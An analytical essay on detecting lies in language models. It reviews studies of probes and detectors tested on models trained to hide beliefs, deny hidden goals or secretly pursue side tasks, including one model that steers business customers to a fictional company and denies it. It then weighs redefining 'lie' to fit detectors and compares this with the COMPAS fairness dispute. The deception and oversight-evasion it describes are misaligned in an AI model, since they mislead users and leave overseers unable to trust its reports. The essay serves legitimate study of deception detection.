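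Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether detectors that work on models prompted to lie also work on models trained to lie. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 0.50. Three detectors that don't read the reasoning had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but they scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the lies.

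That last problem is hard to avoid, because anyone who shows that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected a lie. Every test set therefore consists of lies that somebody could catch in some other way, and leaves out the lies that would matter most, which nobody knows how to confirm.

Small choices also change the results. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study whose probe had detected 96% of lies at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected how the code set the alarm threshold, the probe detected 73.2%.

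Some probes meant to detect truth don't track it. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. They then compared how probes rated "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. Eight of the nine versions of earlier probes they tested tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The ninth passed this test but tended to rate false answers as more truthful on others. The researchers then trained a new probe on examples in which obeying the instruction meant saying something false. It passed this test and separated true from false answers given in character with an AUC of 0.976.

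*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how such mistakes arise. If the model is supposed to answer correctly in every training example, "the true answer" and "the answer it is supposed to give" have the same labels, so more examples of that kind can't show which of the two a probe has learned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the related worry that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. As with concept leakage in image models, the name given to an output is only a guess about what it measures.

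The newest probes are much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts, far more varied than earlier collections. In a test where agents secretly worked on a second task, their best probe reached an AUC of 98.7%, slightly better than language models that read the agents' actions. They also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The wording of a denial doesn't show whether it is a lie, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. The probe's AUC was above 90% for five of the models and 63% for the worst. However, measuring how strongly each model leaned towards admitting it had been untruthful worked about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

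The most puzzling result concerns a model trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so. The probe identified the false denials almost perfectly when the model was talking to business customers, but caught only 2% of the same denials when it was talking to free-tier users, whom it treats normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users might be said to "believe" that it has no hidden goal. A lie, as ordinarily understood, comes from one speaker with one set of beliefs, so it isn't obvious how to apply the concept to this model.

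A probe with a high AUC can also miss many lies and raise mostly false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUC of 0.979 that caught 56.8% of falsifications at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. If the probe performed as it did at the 2% rate on 100,000 statements that included 100 lies, it would catch about 57 lies and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

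### Making the detector right by definition

An overseer faced with figures like these might be tempted to adjust the concept instead of the detector. Suppose a company examines 1,000 of its model's statements and finds 100 lies in the ordinary sense. A probe reads the model's own category, which overlaps with lying but also takes in some harmless fiction:

| | In the model's category | Outside it | Total |
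| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lies | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Harmless fictions | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Other honest statements | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| Total | 145 | 855 | 1,000 |

The detector finds 85 of the 100 lies, or 85%. Of its 145 alarms, 85 are right, or 59%.

Now the company redefines "lie" as anything in the model's category. By that definition there are 145 lies, and the detector finds all of them with no false alarms, although neither the model nor the probe has changed. Fifteen lies no longer count as lies, and 60 stories now do. The perfect score is worthless as evidence that the detector works, because no statement could now count as an error.

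The problem gets worse if the company acts on the new figure. Suppose it trains the model to stop telling stories and nothing else changes. Reported lies fall from 145 to 85, a drop of 41%, but customers still hear the same 100 lies. This is Strawson's worry about changing the subject, except that here the answer may harm the people who asked the original question.

The 15 missing lies probably aren't a random sample. They are the ones the model doesn't group with the rest, so a later model that lied mostly in that way would appear almost honest.

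Von Klinski and colleagues' definition is less dangerous, because it adds role-played falsehoods to the category and isn't designed to fit what a detector finds. It would still mislead a newspaper reader who saw only the resulting count of "lies".

### Who relies on the common word

The meaning of "lie" also matters outside oversight. A contract that forbids deceptive replies is useful only if both sides would classify most replies alike. A person accused of lying can answer "I believed it" or "I was telling a story". If a lie is whatever activates a feature, neither defence is relevant and the accusation loses much of its point. And people who are told how often a model lies will use the ordinary meaning to decide how far to trust it.

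Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, explains why some concepts are hard to redesign. Specific concepts, such as "closed-loop control" in engineering, have a defined function in one practice, and the experts who use them can change them. Generic concepts, such as control or responsibility, serve different functions in many practices and are tied to many other concepts. Nobody can redesign them for one purpose without affecting their other uses and the concepts tied to them, and it is unclear who would have the authority to try. "Knowing falsehood" is specific, but "lie" seems clearly generic, because courts, parents and newspapers all use it.

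In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues, roughly, that a concept gains authority over the people who use it by meeting needs they have in their circumstances. People often rely on others for information they can't check, so they need a way to identify those who abuse that reliance. The company's new category meets this need less well than the old one because it misses 15 abuses. A model's grouping came from training that rewarded other things, such as predicting text, so it has no such authority over customers.

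Queloz and Friedemann Bieber have also argued that liberal democracies should be glad that meanings are hard to change on purpose, because the power to control them could end up in the wrong hands. They make an exception for professions that need to coordinate their terms. That fits van de Poel's distinction well. If they are right, the lack of control over meaning may be partly a safeguard.

Teresa Marques warns in *Amelioration vs. Perversion* that deliberately revising a concept can corrupt it as well as improve it, even when the reformer has good intentions. The redefined "lie" may be an example of such corruption. The word still carries condemnation but now applies to different statements, and the company that chose the definition also publishes the score.

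Flanigan and Davis (2022), in *Plain Language Politics*, object to revising shared political words at all. They argue that it rarely causes the social change reformers want and often provokes a backlash, that it favours educated elites, and that it disrespects people who use the words differently. In one of their examples, an employee complains of "sexual misconduct" because colleagues promote sexist podcasts and display sexualised images, although the company's policy was written with a narrower meaning in mind. Their evidence about backlash comes from partisan politics and may not apply to technical reports, which few people read. The objection about elites applies better, because a small group of engineers would be choosing the terms for everyone who talks to the model. Flanigan and Davis concede that plain language can preserve the injustices already built into it.

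Rachel Sterken, another philosopher of language, has defended the disruption caused by using a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. Communication breaks down, which can lead people to examine what the word meant and whether it should mean that. An auditor who announces that a model "lied" 60 times in a storytelling app might start a useful argument about what the makers of such apps owe young children. But this works only if the audience notices that the word is being used oddly. A percentage in a safety report looks normal, so the disruption would probably never happen.

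Shared meanings can also erode when no one sets out to change them. Lena Wang (2026) argued in a conference talk that AI models themselves act as conceptual engineers, because the categories they construct when making predictions differ from human categories and can replace them, including the ones people use to understand who they are.

### Two meanings of a fair risk score

Something close to this has already happened with the word "fair". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, had given in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated about 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica called this bias. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were fair because a given score meant about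 the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues then proved that no imperfect tool can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is

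*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose that in both groups 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend (*V*), and the tool misses 40% of those who reoffend (*m*). If half of the first group reoffends, the tool wrongly flags 40% of the people in it who don't. If 40% of the second group reoffends, it wrongly flags only 27%. Because the reoffending rates differ, the tool cannot keep *V* and *m* equal across the groups without wrongly flagging a larger share of non-reoffenders in the first.

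Each side could truthfully call COMPAS fair or unfair by its own definition, and a county official who read only that word would not have known which definition was meant. Separate names for the two properties, such as "predictive parity" and "error rate balance", made it much clearer that the two sides disagreed about which mistakes matter more, which no measurement of COMPAS could settle.

The comparison has a limit, because both definitions partly fit the ordinary idea of fairness, whereas bedtime stories barely fit the ordinary idea of lying. If a technical meaning of "fair" could cause that much confusion even though it captured part of the common meaning, a detector's meaning of "lie" should cause more.

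### A public word and a technical word

The obvious compromise is to keep "lie" for the public standard and give the model's category a separate name. In the example, the company would report 145 alarms of type L and an estimated 100 lies. Engineers could study type L freely, and customers would get an answer to their question.

The compromise works only if somebody translates between the two figures and somebody else checks the translation. A checker who read the 145 alarms would find that 60 were fictions. Finding the 15 missed lies is harder, because they are scattered among 855 statements that raised no alarm. A checker who read 50 of those statements at random would have about a 40% chance of finding no lies. A company that reviewed only its alarms would not learn that the category was too narrow.

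Careful reading isn't always enough to detect deception. When a model denies having a hidden goal, a checker needs to know how it was trained, and usually only the developer knows that. But the developer also has the most to gain from reporting little deception, so an outside auditor with access to training records would be a better choice. Ordinary users could judge the borderline cases, since the public standard is theirs.

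Even independent labels need checking. Cooney and colleagues had an automated reviewer re-examine part of a public benchmark. The benchmark marks a reply as a lie when a model under pressure gives a wrong answer it wouldn't otherwise give. The reviewer disagreed with the official correct answer for 34% of the supposed lies, so some of those replies may have been true.

Courts have tried a form of translation too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required written warnings about the tool's limits. The warnings caution judges, but they don't convert the score into an answer to the question a judge has to decide. Working through contrasting cases might help more. *Alignment Games* describes how two people can use the same phrase but attend to different features or prioritize them differently, and suggests using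 examples to reveal these differences. An engineer and a regulator could sort the same twenty statements and discuss the ones they sorted differently.

People also tend to replace technical terms with common words. Hollinsworth and colleagues explain why they detect knowing falsehoods and not deception, but they write in their subtitle that probes "catch unverbalized deception". If even researchers who chose the careful term return to the common one, journalists and sales departments surely will too.

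### A case for changing the standard

The best case against leaving the public standard alone starts from the fact that developers can sometimes edit a model's beliefs. The ordinary concept of a lie developed for speakers whose beliefs nobody else could easily edit. As Cooney and colleagues note, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might sincerely come to believe it. A shop could likewise train its model to believe, falsely, that every parcel leaves within a day. The model would then mislead thousands of customers without lying, because it would believe what it told them.

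We can still blame the shop in ordinary language if it did this on purpose. But the false belief might be an accident of training. In that case no one has lied and, if deceiving requires intent, no one has deceived, yet customers are as badly informed as if someone had. Overseers who look first for belief and intent would be trying to establish the two things that are hardest to establish in a model, and they would miss this harm altogether.

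The proposal would therefore call a model deceptive when it systematically leaves people with false beliefs that its developer could reasonably have prevented, whatever the model believes. Consumer law offers a precedent, since US regulators can treat an advertisement as deceptive without proving that the advertiser meant to mislead. On Queloz's view, the concept's authority could even require this change, because people who rely on machines need protection that people who relied on neighbours did not. The reason for the change also differs in kind from the one in the worked example, because it concerns the effect on hearers and would be just as good if no detector existed.

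Intent still matters for other purposes. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away, whereas a model that deceives strategically might work to defeat the measurement. An overseer who used one word for both could respond to strategic deception as if it were a habit. That is a reason to widen "deceptive" in the rules about what customers may be told, but to keep using "lie" only when the speaker knows the statement is false.
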